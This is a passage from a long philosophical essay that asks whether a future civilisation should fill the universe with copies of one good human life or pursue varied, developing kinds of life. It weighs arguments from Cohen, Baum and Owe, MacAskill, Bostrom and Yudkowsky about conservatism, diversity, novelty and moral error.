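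Bostrom and Ord also note that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, since a wide stretch of a scale is more likely to contain a local optimum than a narrow one. Minds wholly unlike ours would probably differ from us on many scales at once. The test therefore seriously challenges someone who wants to hold human lifespan or intelligence at its present level, but is a weaker challenge to someone who only objects to strange new minds replacing humanity.

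### Improving without replacing

How much change Cohen's view permits depends on what counts as keeping a thing. He wanted All Souls College in Oxford, for example, to remain "what (but not therefore exactly as) it is". Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu observe that the college has acquired plumbing and electricity while remaining the same institution. They call a change organic if it respects the value a thing already has and doesn't break our sense of its heritage. A glass tower in the main quadrangle would not be an organic change, even if it were built gradually over a century. They admit that the boundary is hard to draw.

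Human beings have changed organically too. Average IQ scores have risen over several generations and, according to Steven Pinker, violence has declined over a longer period. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu think few people would regret either change. They also argue that some enhancements conserve what people already value. Drugs that slow ageing could preserve a person's memory and hearing, and a husband whose pathological envy is ruining his marriage might take a drug to save it. Cohen wanted envy to remain part of human nature, but in this case keeping it would destroy the marriage, which matters far more to the couple.

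They accept that Cohen's bias can count against a radical break. They discuss a case from the philosopher Robert Sparrow in which the species is altered so that every newborn is female. Cohen's reasons could count against this even if it promised better consequences, because it would separate future people so sharply from the humanity we know. But his reasons do not support preventing all change to human nature.

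### Do these reasons favour copies?

The case for protecting *David* does not imply that we should make a trillion replicas of it. If *David* matters partly because of its history, even an exact replica lacks what we wanted to preserve, because a new copy has very little historical significance. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that even consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, can explain many of Cohen's cases by valuing historical significance for its own sake.

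The same is true of people. *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement* (Kahane, Pugh and Savulescu, 2016) discusses the philosopher Thomas Hurka's view that partiality towards a person or group depends on a shared history and the good it has produced. Hurka says a man has reason to be partial to his wife, but none to be partial to a clone of her who has all her good qualities and no past with him. On this view, the music teacher's husband has a special reason to want her to live, but that gives him no reason to want copies of her around other stars.

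Nebel distinguishes caring about a thing from wanting more things like it. We should want the music teacher's life to go well because she is worth caring about, but this doesn't give us a reason to create someone else. On this account, even if Cohen's concern is for humanity as a whole, it need not be a reason to create more humans. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu go further and suggest that Cohen's view seems to favour extending existing lives over bringing new generations into existence. A civilisation could respect every reason Cohen gives by looking after the people and traditions it already has, while leaving the rest of space to minds of other kinds.

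A desire to preserve humanity might justify some copying as insurance. If each of ten human settlements had an independent 10 per cent chance of dying out, the chance of losing all ten would be one in ten billion. The benefit of adding more would soon become negligible, so insurance could never require filling every galaxy. Identical settlements would also be poor insurance against a disease or a political mistake to which they were all vulnerable.

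Traditions are even less suited to exact repetition than people are. A music teacher in 1600 had never heard a piano, and much of what music teachers teach today did not exist. The tradition has survived because people kept adding to it and arguing about how to play. A universe filled with copies of one town and its lessons would contain an immense amount of music teaching, but the tradition would stop developing once the copying began.

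This is also why Scheffler's argument counts against the Uniform future in its strictest form. If exact copies of the cancer researcher work in a trillion towns, they all make the same discoveries and the same mistakes, and medicine advances no further than it would with one of her. Copies who kept learning together could carry her work forward, but then their learning, rather than the copying, would answer Scheffler's concern. Agar's argument doesn't support copying either, because people can exercise human capacities in an enormous variety of lives.

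Of the four arguments for keeping people as they are, only the argument from certainty still gives a reason to fill space with humans. If humans are the only minds known to have good lives, and good lives are worth creating, then a cautious civilisation has a reason to create many humans. But the argument supports a varied human population just as much as a uniform one, since a monk and a shopkeeper are as certainly conscious as the music teacher.

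Copying the teacher exactly would not reliably avoid the risk that a new human life goes badly, even though her own life has gone well. To be sure of getting the same life again, someone would have to reproduce everything that happens to her, which in practice probably means simulating her and her town on a computer. The simulated teacher would be an untried mind, since nobody knows whether running the right program is enough for consciousness. A biological clone would almost certainly be conscious, but she would meet different people and have different luck, so the original teacher's good life would guarantee very little about hers.

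The argument would also weaken as people learned more. A civilisation with tens of thousands of years ahead of it could study a few digital minds before deciding whether to create more. If it became confident that some of them had good lives, it would no longer have this reason to prefer humans. A permanent rule that only humans may settle the galaxies would be hard to defend on grounds of certainty, because it would still apply after the uncertainty had gone.

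## The case that variety is good in itself

The medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas thought an angel was better than a stone, but he denied that two angels must therefore be better than an angel and a stone. Baum and Owe cite this as an early version of the idea that, other things equal, two types of thing are better than one. If an angel is worth 10 and a stone 1, adding the values gives 20 for two angels and 11 for the mixed pair. Someone who prefers the mixed pair has to say either that the second angel adds much less than the first, or that the pair has some value that neither member has alone.

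Philosophers have used a related idea, the principle of plenitude, to explain why God would create so many different beings. On this principle, a perfectly good and all-powerful God would want many forms of worthwhile life, not just the best one. In his Forethought draft, MacAskill connects the principle with Plato, Plotinus, Leibniz and the historian of ideas Arthur Lovejoy, and takes this long tradition as a sign that his own preference for variety isn't idiosyncratic.

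However, an all-powerful God has unlimited material and could add stones without making fewer angels. Plenitude therefore requires only that new kinds of good life be worth adding. A civilisation with a fixed stock of matter would have to give up some of the best lives to make room for other kinds, and justifying that requires a stronger principle.

### Does each further member add less?

Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*, proposed that adding people does more good when few people exist than when many do, even apart from any effect on those who already exist. He noted that people go to great lengths to save the last few members of an endangered species simply because so few remain, and suggested that something similar might be true of human beings.

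One way to model the proposal is to multiply average welfare by a number that rises with the size of the population, *n*, but gradually levels off. Suppose that number is 100*n*/(*n* + 100), and that everyone has welfare 80. The 11th person then adds about 66 points of value, the 101st about 20, and the 1,001st less than 1. The total value stays below 8,000 however large the population is.

This does not yet favour variety, because *n* counts people regardless of what they are like. To favour a thousand different people over a thousand copies of the music teacher, the decline would have to apply separately to each kind of life, so that the first person of a new kind added as much as the first person of any other kind.

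Another objection to Hurka's proposal, as *The diminishing marginal value of happy people* argues, is that it doesn't improve on the total and average views it was supposed to reconcile. In *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, Spears and Stefánsson (2024) fitted two leading theories of this type to plausible assumptions about how many people ever live and how well off they are. They also assumed a very weak version of the principle that adding good lives doesn't make an outcome worse. Under these assumptions, both theories turned out nearly the same as the total view.

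The example of endangered species may not support Hurka either. *Rarity and endangerment* (2024) argues that individual animals typically matter as a means to preserving their species, and that this value tends to rise exponentially as the species becomes rarer. On this view, the last ten rhinos are precious because there could be no more rhinos without them, even if a rhino's life has the same value in itself however many others there are.

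Wanting the species to survive could still be a way of valuing variety. Livermore notes that many people think there are reasons to avoid causing extinctions beyond the species' usefulness to humans. But the philosopher Elliott Sober, whose argument Baum and Owe discuss, points out that some environmentalists care a great deal about every extinction, even though losing a few species out of a great many reduces diversity only slightly.

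Neil Levy makes the same point about cultures. He imagines an "assimilation machine" that painlessly turns the willing members of a minority culture into members of the majority. Those who change may benefit, but the disappearance of their culture still seems bad. Levy argues that where many other cultures remain, the loss of diversity is too small to explain this reaction.

People's regret in these cases is probably at least partly about losing a particular species or culture. That is closer to Cohen's reason for preserving *David* than to a reason for creating new kinds of mind around distant stars. The case for variety therefore needs examples in which nothing that already exists is under threat.

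### Three thought experiments about diversity

Baum and Owe give three such examples in their paper for the philosophy journal *Inquiry*. The first adapts Moore's test of imagining a thing existing alone and asking whether its existence would be good.

Baum and Owe consider a case in which the universe is about to dissolve into nothing and humanity can save only the contents of one indestructible space capsule. It can send three cups, three balls, three shoes, or one of each. Baum and Owe would send one of each, even though nobody will ever see the objects. They think a second cup would add less value than the first. But they worry that the objects matter only as the last relics of human civilisation, much as Napoleon's hat matters only because it was his.

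To remove that connection, they replace the objects with a blargh, a criftula and a dombit, which are known only to differ from each other. They still favour one of each, and would hope for that outcome even if the selection were random. They confidently conclude that diversity is intrinsically valuable in at least some cases.

Because the objects are invented, sentiment about human relics can't explain a preference for variety, but knowing nothing about the objects might. If you know nothing about three kinds of object, taking one of each is a sensible precaution, because three of the same kind might all be worthless.

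A better version of the test puts three people in the capsule whose lives will go equally well whoever else is there. Baum and Owe again prefer a more diverse group, even if all three are violent bank robbers. In this version, nobody benefits from having more diverse companions, and nobody has to guess which lives are good.

Baum and Owe are less sure about the case where the three passengers are in excruciating pain. They tentatively prefer one type of pain to three, since the existence of each type may be bad in itself. This case limits what a defender of variety should claim, as does an objection from Mathieu Bouville and Sahotra Sarkar, who point out that a healthy and wealthy population would become more diverse if some of its members were sick or poor. Baum and Owe reply that these are differences in how much of a good thing people have, whereas the usual intuitions about diversity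 concern differences in type. A defender of the Developing future can want many kinds of good life without wanting anyone to live badly.

In the second thought experiment, which concerns larger amounts of diversity, a box makes whatever is put into it as diverse as possible without changing anything else about it. Baum and Owe ask whether it would be good to put things in the box, including the whole human population. They feel some attraction to a moderate amount of diversity, because a very diverse world might be incoherent, but on balance they think more diversity is better.

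They suspect that the happy medium appeals to people partly because real ecosystems and societies stop working well when they become too diverse, and partly because people judge the result as they would a painting. They also think people struggle to grasp such complexity. But this last point also counts against their own conclusion, because if people can't properly imagine extreme diversity, the feeling that it would be better is weak evidence too.

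The box also shows how much depends on the definition of variety. Suppose it leaves everyone with a common language and gives each person a second language unrelated to anyone else's. The result scores very high on all three of Stirling's components (number, balance and difference), but the overall pattern is perfectly regular, since each second language has exactly one speaker.

Baum and Owe also tentatively prefer some variety in how common each type is. Given 100 objects, they would choose 80 to 90 types, with some more common than others, over 100 types with one object each. They might object similarly to a universe whose inhabitants differed from each other at random, because it could resemble television static, where no two patches match but they all look much the same.

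In the third thought experiment, a genie offers to rearrange all the matter in the universe into whatever configuration is morally best, within the laws of physics. If only welfare mattered, the best configuration might be a tiling, so choosing a more diverse one might mean giving up some welfare. The two authors disagree about whether to do that. One would use diversity only to break ties between configurations that were otherwise equally good. The other would give up some welfare for it, but not much. Both think diversity matters little compared with other intrinsic values, though they list this among their less certain findings.

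Their disagreement has large practical consequences. In the earlier allocation example, life A yielded 10 points of welfare per unit. If life B yielded 9.999, dividing the 1,000 units equally would reduce total welfare by half a point out of 10,000, yet the author who uses diversity only to break ties would still have to give every unit to A. The other author would presumably accept the division, and might accept it even if B yielded 9 and the loss were 500 points. Exact ties may be rare, so someone could agree that variety is good in itself, use it only to break ties, and still fill the universe with copies.

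### A wonderful moment that nobody has

MacAskill's first argument is meant to show that the loss of variety would be serious. MacAskill asks us to imagine a moment of falling in love, or of creative insight, so wonderful that you would give up years of ordinary happiness to experience it. Another moment is very slightly better and requires the same resources, so the universe is filled with almost endless repetitions of that one, and nobody ever experiences the first. MacAskill feels that such a world has lost something tremendous.

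A sceptic can argue that if you could have only one of the two moments, and remembered neither, you would presumably choose the better one, even if you had already had it a thousand times. The same would be true at every later choice. The sense of loss appears only when someone surveys the whole universe, like the spectator who looks into both sealed rooms. Defenders of variety can reply that a whole universe should be judged from that point of view.

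Even if the loss is real, a civilisation could repair it by creating the missing moment once, which would mean giving up only one repetition of the better moment out of an almost endless supply. The argument therefore supports making each wonderful thing at least once, but gives much less support to dividing resources equally. In practice the difference may not matter much, because there could be so many possible wonderful moments that making each of them once would take up most of the available universe.

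### A population as one long life

MacAskill also argues from the fact that most people would choose a varied life over endless repetition of their best moment. To apply this to whole populations, he uses the "impartial observer" argument, which C. I. Lewis and R. M. Hare made before him and a modified form of which appears in his *What We Owe the Future*. To compare two outcomes, you ask which would be better for you if you had to live every life in each of them. You might live the music teacher's life a trillion times in the Uniform future, whereas you would live as a trillion different people in the Developing future. MacAskill thinks this comparison should carry some weight even if choices between populations are not exactly like choices within a life.

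The thought experiment has to specify what you remember from one life to the next. If you remembered all your previous lives, living the music teacher's life would become unbearable long before the trillionth time. But none of her copies remembers being any of the others, so a fair comparison has to assume that you forget each life before the next begins. Forgetting affects some goods differently from others.

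Suppose you eat a bowl of your favourite ice cream, forget it completely, and eat the same flavour again the next day. The second bowl is plausibly worth as much as the first, because you wanted ice cream that day too and got it.

The case of a great film is less clear. Watching it twice with amnesia in between may seem rather a waste, since you could have seen something else. But people sometimes say they wish they could forget a favourite film and see it for the first time again. If repetition is bad only because you know what will happen, amnesia removes the problem.

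Suppose you are a musician who writes a song, completely forgets it, and then writes the same song again. This seems awful, and the amnesia makes it worse. You wanted to create something new, but you unknowingly put your effort into a song that already existed.

Repetition within a life seems harmless for some pleasures but a serious loss for creative work. If the same is true across a population, variety matters mainly where people make or discover things. Ten people enjoying the same flavour of ice cream would be about as good as ten people enjoying different flavours.

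The comparison can also favour sameness. In one version, called Live Every Life Once, a planner should rank populations as if one person would live every life in them, one after another. People value novelty in some parts of life and constancy in others. Many would rather be married to one person for twenty years than to two people for ten years each, and many would rather keep one religion than change halfway through. Under the planner's rule, this preference for keeping one religion counts in favour of Alice and Bob practising the same religion rather than different ones.

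The marriage example shows a problem with reasoning from one life to many. A long marriage is valuable largely because of what the couple remember and have been through together. If Alice and a stranger on another planet married exact copies of the same man, neither marriage would be longer or deeper for it, because the two women's lives aren't connected by memory and shared history as the two decades of one marriage are.

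Some of the desire for variety probably depends on the same connections. We want to see a new film because we remember the old one, and to visit a new place because we have already explored this one. Such preferences give no reason to want different people to have different experiences. Only a preference we would keep after forgetting our earlier experiences can plausibly extend to different people, and the musician's is the clearest example.

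### First instances

The musician's case resembles MacAskill's third argument, that many goods have special value when they first come into existence. Michelangelo's *David* was worth more than any of its replicas, and each new replica adds some value, but less as their number grows. The first journey to the South Pole was a greater achievement than the thousandth. MacAskill thinks it natural to suppose that lives or experiences might follow the same pattern.

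He also suggests that a welfarist could explain the special value of the original *David* by saying that it made a new type of experience possible, which its replicas did not. This explanation might persuade someone who already thinks new types of experience have extra value, but it assumes that view and so can't be independent evidence for it.

Later expeditions to the South Pole are a poor model for exact copies, because members of the thousandth expedition have maps and know that people can survive the journey. An exact copy of the first expedition, on an exact copy of Earth, has neither advantage, so its members face the same danger with the same courage. If the original and the copy arrive at the same time, neither is first. The copy's journey seems to be as great an achievement for its members as the original's is for theirs.

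Songs and scientific discoveries fit MacAskill's argument better. If two musicians in different galaxies independently write the same song, the universe contains two acts of composing but only one song. The second musician has worked just as hard and may be just as proud, but she has not added a new song.

This suggests that copying affects different parts of a life differently. The music teacher's delight when a pupil finally gets through a difficult piece is like the ice cream, good each time someone feels it. But if she also writes songs, a trillion copies of her would only write the same songs as one of her. A defender of variety could hold that the copies add less through their songwriting, while their happiness counts in full. This fairly modest claim would fit Baum and Owe's view that diversity matters but not very much. It would not support MacAskill's broader claim, which covers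 experiences of every kind.

### Could variety matter only for its effects?

All these arguments rely on intuitions, which might only reflect how often variety is useful. Variety helps people learn, gives them more interesting company, and protects them if they are wrong about what is good. Each of these benefits could explain part of the preference for Variety over Homogeneity.

Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents*, a response to MacAskill, bases its argument on the benefit of variety for learning. It agrees that varied lives are better than copies, but argues that variety is the condition under which value arises, rather than an end in itself. It also denies that a theorist could work out the best future in advance. If it is right, people have to discover good ways of living by trying many of them, and a civilisation that settled on copies would stop searching. *The Reified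 Referent* also grants that exploration can be useful, but warns that a civilisation that valued variety might widen the range of suffering as well as of happiness.

If variety seemed valuable only because people can learn from it, it should stop seeming valuable when nobody can. Nothing exists outside the space capsule, so its passengers can't pass on discoveries to anyone else, yet Baum and Owe still prefer them to be diverse. This is some evidence against the learning explanation, but it isn't conclusive, because a useful rule can keep shaping people's intuitions where it no longer applies, much as a zoo visitor may flinch from a snake behind glass.

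The reader of Forethought's newsletter who doubted that the cellist's copies could have good relationships explains the reaction differently. He thinks a diverse world seems better because it is better for the people who live there, who have real friends and meet people unlike themselves. If so, the intuition is about welfare, and anyone who used it as evidence that variety has separate value would be mistaken about how well off the copies are.

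A survey could test this explanation by comparing the universe full of cellists with a universe full of copies of one planet, where eight billion different people have real friendships and neighbours who can surprise them. If company were all that mattered, people who objected to the cellists should not object to the planets. Many would probably object less to the planets, which would suggest that part of the original intuition was about welfare. Some would presumably still think it a pity that every planet was the same, and their objection would need a different explanation.

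The third practical benefit is protection against moral error. Another reader of the newsletter argues that a diversity of minds is a hedge against uncertainty about what is good and which minds are sentient. Suppose that life A yields 10 points per unit and life B yields 9, and that each kind of mind has an independent 60 per cent chance of having any experiences.

| Use of the 1,000 units | Expected welfare | Chance of no welfare at all |
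|---|---:|---:|
| All on life A | 6,000 | 40% |
| Half on A and half on B | 5,700 | 16% |

Someone who cares only about expected welfare should still choose A, but someone averse to risk may well prefer the mixture, and would then have a reason to create two kinds of life without thinking variety good in itself. Baum and Owe describe something similar about moral disagreement. A person confident in her own values may see a society full of such disagreement as one in which many people are pursuing the wrong ends, while a person who doubts her values has more reason to want the disagreement to continue.

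Hedging can't explain a preference for very great variety, though. If ten kinds of mind each have the same 60 per cent chance of having experiences, independently of one another, the risk that none of them does is only about one in ten thousand, and an eleventh kind would make little difference. The kinds must also differ in the respect that is uncertain. If the doubt is whether digital minds are conscious, creating some biological ones helps, but a million digital poets who each write in a different style are no better as a hedge than a million copies of one of them.

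## The case for a civilisation that keeps developing

The arguments for variety don't require anyone to learn or invent anything, so they apply just as well to a world of many peoples who never change. There are three main further reasons to want civilisation to keep changing. There may be better ways of living that nobody has tried. Present values probably contain serious mistakes, which an unchanging society would keep. And learning may be part of what makes a life good.

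Of these three, only learning is a reason to value change for its own sake. Discovery and correction matter because of what they lead to, so a defender of the total view can want both.

### Lives outside the human range

Nate Soares, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, thinks the best possible future would probably look unrecognisably alien to us. He wants human culture and knowledge to keep growing, and he wants people to build new kinds of mind, become them, and perhaps meet others in space. Some of these minds might live up to human ideals better than human brains can. He hopes his descendants will have goals that baffle him, as children's goals have always baffled their parents.

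In *Transhumanist Values* (2005), Bostrom gives a reason to expect that lives better than any human life are possible. Chimpanzees can't understand what it is like to be human, with our philosophies and complicated friendships, and we may be just as unable to picture modes of being (sets of capacities and other general features of a life) beyond our own. If human brains can reach only a small part of what is possible, it would be quite a coincidence for the best lives to fall inside that part.

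Bostrom argues that something can be good for us even if we can't appreciate it. He draws on a theory from the philosopher David Lewis, on which something is a value for you if you would want to want it once you knew it fully and were thinking clearly. A woman who has never heard music may not care about it, yet music could still be one of her values. The argument is less convincing for the pleasures of minds very different from ours, because getting to know those pleasures might require becoming a different sort of creature. Agar, who holds that value is relative to species, would deny that such a creature's wants are evidence of what is good for a human.

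The unexplored range must also contain plenty of bad lives, and we have no reason to expect an untried life picked at random to be better than the music teacher's. But explorers can keep what works and abandon the rest. Suppose each new kind of life has an independent 1 per cent chance of being better than any human life. After 300 trials, the chance of having found at least one better life is about 95 per cent. The drawback is that somebody has to live the lives that turn out badly.

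People are also poor judges of unfamiliar futures. In *The path to utopia* (2024), an episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking, Bostrom says that a small improvement, such as a world without childhood leukaemia, is easy to welcome, but that a long series of improvements eventually produces a world that no longer seems attractive. He suggests that this is because our goals depend on our present circumstances. The host, Spencer Greenberg, repeats a story, which he isn't certain is true, about a tribe of herders whose afterlife contained nothing new to them. It was just like ordinary life except that the cows gave more milk.

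Soares thinks people sometimes exaggerate how unimaginable the future is. He expects he could recognise that a great many minds were enjoying themselves, even if he needed a lot of help to see what they were enjoying. If the best lives were wholly beyond our understanding, we could not aim at them. He also thinks there is plenty to explore without going far beyond present levels of intelligence, although he believes staying near those levels would rule out most of the possibilities. Unlike copies of one town, a changing civilisation of humans would therefore have some of the benefits of discovery.

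### Mistakes that an unchanging society would keep

MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) that any utopia we designed today would probably look abhorrent to wiser descendants. Writers since Plato have described utopias that look quite dystopian to us, and each generation was confident despite making mistakes that its descendants found obvious.

He therefore recommends aiming for what he calls viatopia, an intermediate society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. People lost in the wilderness can climb to higher ground and look around even if they don't know where they should end up. For a society, the equivalent might include keeping many futures open, helping people reflect on their values, and arranging public debate so that better arguments win out over time.

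People in the Uniform future could still make moral mistakes, even though all their lives go well by assumption, because a mistake need not harm the people who make it. *Book review* (2024), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor about Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, quotes a footnote in which Bostrom imagines visitors to Earth who insist on preserving human "predator populations" such as psychopathic killers and despotic death squads. He thinks our own wish to preserve nature with all its predators is just as callous. If each copy of the music teacher's town includes the surrounding fields, every copy repeats the death of every mouse that an owl eats there. If Bostrom is right, it is callous to preserve this, but the townspeople could be perfectly happy and see nothing wrong with it.

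The founders' mistake might also be the copying itself, if they filled the universe with a good life when a far better one was possible. Nobody in the towns would be able to notice this, since none of them would have seen the alternative.

The history MacAskill cites may show only that values change, since people whose values had changed without improving would also find their ancestors obviously wrong. In *What might we infer about optimized futures?*, Magnus Vinding notes that computing power has clearly increased, but finds it much less clear that values and institutions have moved in any particular direction, let alone improved.

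There is still a good reason not to lock in today's values. When generations disagree deeply about how to live, at most one of them can be entirely right, and it would be very lucky if that generation were in charge when the copying began. However, this argument supports keeping the ability to change more than it supports change itself, because a society that had corrected all its mistakes would gain nothing by revising its values again.

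### Boredom and learning

Fun Theory is Yudkowsky's name for the study of how enjoyable a future could be. The LessWrong entry *Fun Theory* lists "Will we ever run out of fun?" among its questions. It also mentions the complaint, shared by George Orwell, that authors can't imagine a utopia where anyone would want to live.

Yudkowsky's *Complex Novelty* starts with Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*. Peer lives in a simulation, with software that gives him a new vocation at random intervals. He has spent 67 years studying the brain, written more than 300 comic operas and contributed new results to mathematics. He now carves table legs, has finished 162,329, and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000.

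Yudkowsky finds this horrifying, though Peer is enjoying himself enormously. He objects that Peer learns nothing new from carving the latest table leg, and that a mind which changes so little is "scarcely experiencing time". If Yudkowsky is right, a good life requires more than enjoyment.

One problem with learning is that it uses up what there is to learn. Someone who solves a Rubik's Cube for the first time may discover that a sequence of moves can swap two pieces and leave nearly everything else in place. A larger cube would still challenge them, but they couldn't make that discovery again. Cleverer people learn faster, so they would seem to run out of things to learn sooner.

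Yudkowsky replies that cleverer minds also have more to learn. A chimpanzee would not exhaust the cube quickly, because it couldn't understand the cube at all. The problems worth working on are neither trivial nor impossible, and as people learn, some problems become too easy while others that were out of reach become merely very hard. The number of problems a mind can represent grows exponentially with its size. Yudkowsky thinks there would be more enjoyable problems than anyone could use even if their number grew only with the square of the mind's size, so that doubling the mind gave it four times as many. This depends on how much faster larger minds learn, which he does not estimate. If doubling a mind's size made it learn eight times as fast, it would get through four times as many problems in half the time.

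He thinks some repetition is fine. Nobody should want to become bored with breathing, or with changing their beliefs when the evidence changes. He thinks we should look for novelty at the levels between these, in the particular things people do and find out. Replaying a video game level with slightly different colours would not count. He also thinks some rational minds would not share this preference. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would look for better methods until further search was no longer worthwhile, then repeat the best one it had found.

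Some readers doubted that even most humans share this desire for novelty. One pointed out that many people are happy to go on winning in the same way year after year, as long as they keep getting money and status. Yudkowsky answered that such lives look repetitive only from a distance, since these people don't eat the same food or watch the same film every day. Another reader jokingly asked whether he would carve "not even four" legs to make a table. The joke is fair, because plenty of worthwhile activities teach people very little, and a theory that condemns them is probably wrong to treat one good thing as the whole of a good life.

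Even if learning is essential to a good life, it doesn't follow that civilisation has to develop. The music teacher learns to walk, to read, to play and to manage a class of bored twelve-year-olds. All of it is new to her, although billions of her copies have learned the same things. Ninety years is too short a time to learn everything in a culture, even one that never changes. Bostrom takes the point further in *Deep Utopia*, joking that his lectures will probably never be as interesting to his students as the toy xylophone they received when they turned one. If what mattered were how much of a person's experience is new to them, the best future might consist of endless childhoods. Bostrom suggests that operating at a more sophisticated level compensates adults for having fewer new experiences.

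A developing civilisation matters more to people who live for thousands of years, because they might exhaust an unchanging culture. It would also matter more if people could copy skills directly from one brain to another. One commenter on *Complex Novelty* argues that copying a skill would then take no effort, while learning it the slow way would feel like pretending. In such a society, only discoveries that were new to everyone would give people the satisfaction of finding something out.

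### When change goes wrong

Our descendants could also come to want things we would be right to reject. Vinding suggests that competition within or between civilisations could change their values, and he thinks change through reflection is perhaps less likely. He adds that rapid expansion into space might make a civilisation harder to coordinate and let its goals drift. Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile* that a future lacking just one important human value might be worth almost nothing. If he is right, the losses from such changes could be very large.

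Soares hopes for descendants who would baffle us, but this does not commit him to welcoming whatever they value. He thinks present values can be flawed only relative to some deeper standard that people already have, at least in outline. For example, when people came to care about strangers as well as relatives, they were developing a sympathy they already had. On this view, a change is an improvement if people would endorse it after learning more and thinking longer, however odd it looks to them now.

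How a change comes about therefore matters. Suppose the music teacher's descendants give up music. They might have discovered an art they find richer in every way that music was rich. Or employers might have preferred minds with no hobbies, until no others were left. Someone who saw only the resulting silent town could not tell which had happened.

The people inside may not be able to tell either, since by then they will judge the change by their new values. As a partial safeguard, Soares suggests that dissatisfied groups should always be able to leave and try another way of organising themselves. He is fairly optimistic about human societies if this is possible, but otherwise sees a big chance of a society falling into a bad state and never getting out. Space gives such groups somewhere to go, but they could drift too.

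### How likely success has to be

How much risk is worth taking depends on how much better a developing future would be than a safe, static one. Suppose the static future has a value of 1, and the developing future is worth *k* if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. If the probability of success is *p*, the developing future has an expected value of *p* × *k*, so it is better in expectation only if *p* is greater than 1/*k*. If success would be ten times as good as the static future, the chance of success has to be above 10 per cent, but if it would be only 1.2 times as good, the chance has to be above about 83 per cent.

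Failure need not have zero value. Descendants who drifted somewhat might still have fairly good lives, and a cruel civilisation could be much worse than an empty universe. If failure has value *f*, where *f* is below 1, the expected value of developing is *pk* + (1 − *p*)*f*. This exceeds 1 when *p* is greater than (1 − *f*)/(*k* − *f*).

| Value of a failed developing future | Chance of success needed if *k* = 1.2 | If *k* = 2 | If *k* = 10 |
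|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Half as good as the static future (0.5) | 71% | 33% | 5% |
| Worth nothing (0) | 83% | 50% | 10% |
| As bad as the static future is good (−1) | 91% | 67% | 18% |
| Ten times as bad (−10) | 98% | 92% | 55% |

Much of the disagreement about development is therefore likely to be about *k*, and so about how much of the possible value present-day kinds of life can already provide. Someone who thinks they can provide most of it should be very cautious, while someone who thinks they can provide only a tenth can accept a large risk of wasting the universe. But even the second person needs a better than even chance of success if failure could be as bad as in the last row.

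The calculation favours the static future by treating its success as certain. That future would need institutions that never failed, and its founders would have to be right that the life they copied was good. If it had only an 80 per cent chance of working, and both futures were worth nothing if they failed, a developing future with *k* = 1.2 would need a 67 per cent chance of success to match its expected value, instead of 83 per cent.

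A civilisation also doesn't have to make this choice for the whole universe at once. Suppose a static future is worth 1, *k* is 10, the chance of success is 20 per cent and failure is worth −10. Developing everywhere has an expected value of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 10, or −6, which is far worse than the static future. Now suppose the civilisation tries the new way of life with 1 per cent of its resources, and adopts it everywhere only if the trial goes well. If the trial fails, the total is 0.99 − 0.1, or 0.89. The expected value is then 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0.89, or about 2.7, which is well above the value of the static future.

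This result assumes that people outside the trial can recognise a failure and contain it. They might manage both if the trial produced an unhappy new species. But if it produced a persuasive but mistaken ideology, the people who were supposed to judge it might be persuaded by it, and so neither recognise the failure nor contain it.

### Whether novelty runs out

Some kinds of development will probably end. Vinding expects technology to improve until it reaches physical limits. If computing continues to improve at its present rate, and current physics is roughly right, he estimates that it will reach its limits within about 250 years, which is about 0.3 per cent of the 87,000 years that humanity might have left on Earth. Unknown physics could postpone the end, but he thinks civilisation would presumably reach the limits of that too. Even then, a civilisation could acquire more territory and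 information, run different programs on its perfected machines, or change its goals.

Art and understanding might last longer. In *Complex Novelty*, Yudkowsky looks for evidence that deep insights never run out, and finds some in the busy beaver problem. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a fixed table of rules. The busy beaver number for a given number of internal states is the most steps that any machine with that many states can take and still eventually stop. For one to four states, the numbers are 1, 6, 21 and 107. For five, Yudkowsky could give 47,176,870 only as a conjecture, but mathematicians proved it in 2024.

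No single program can calculate these numbers for every size of machine. Yudkowsky takes this to suggest that larger champions keep doing something new, which nobody could have worked out by understanding the smaller ones. If so, there will always be more to learn. He calls the argument suggestive but inconclusive. Even if it succeeds, the new things may not be worth learning. One commenter can't see why solving the latest irrelevant mathematical problem is better than carving the latest table leg.

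Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* considers a world where technology has solved every practical problem and people may live for a very long time. According to *Book Review*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Bostrom is unsure whether someone who lived for a billion years would run out of possible art. He suggests that whenever they did, they could slightly change what they find interesting, so that they noticed ever finer differences. This is uncomfortably close to Peer's solution of altering himself to love table legs. Anyone who objects to Peer's alteration has to explain how small or gradual an alteration must be to be acceptable.

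Bostrom also suggests that many pleasures don't depend on novelty. A few decades of study might permanently exhaust what one person can find interesting in Shakespeare, but he thinks the 162,330th cup of tea, on your 200th birthday, may be worth as much as one from a century earlier. Like the forgotten bowl of ice cream, this example suggests that people could still live well after their civilisation ran out of new things.

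He also denies that life would have to be tedious once growth ended. He compares it to a "living kaleidoscope", whose patterns keep changing according to fixed rules. Whether this would satisfy Yudkowsky depends on whether each new pattern taught people something, in which case learning would not really have ended. Patterns that were merely different from each other would be like the game level with new colours.

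In a review of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, also titled *Deep Utopia*, Matthew Hammerton (2024) describes the book as optimistic overall but notes that Bostrom does not defend any account of how to weigh different sources of value against each other. Without one, it is hard to say how much enjoyment of simple things like tea would make up for the loss of works like Shakespeare's.

Complete knowledge might even destroy some things that people enjoy. *Book Review* gives the example of weightlifting. If scientists fully understood genes and training, a computer could predict exactly how much each athlete would be able to lift in a year, and there would be little point in holding a competition. The review raises the possibility that people might go to places where they could forget what they knew and lower their intelligence to an ordinary human level, or might spend a century living as Napoleon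 with almost no memory of their earlier lives. A highly developed civilisation could then contain many lives rather like present-day ones, though the people living them would have tried the alternatives first.

### Exploration and what comes after it

If development eventually ends, the three reasons for it support different outcomes afterwards. The hope of discovery supports exploring for a long time and then adopting whatever turned out best. On the total view, that would normally mean copying the life that produces the most wellbeing for the resources it uses, much as Yudkowsky's paperclip machine repeats the best method it has found. Anyone who wants a varied society after the exploration ends needs a separate argument for variety.

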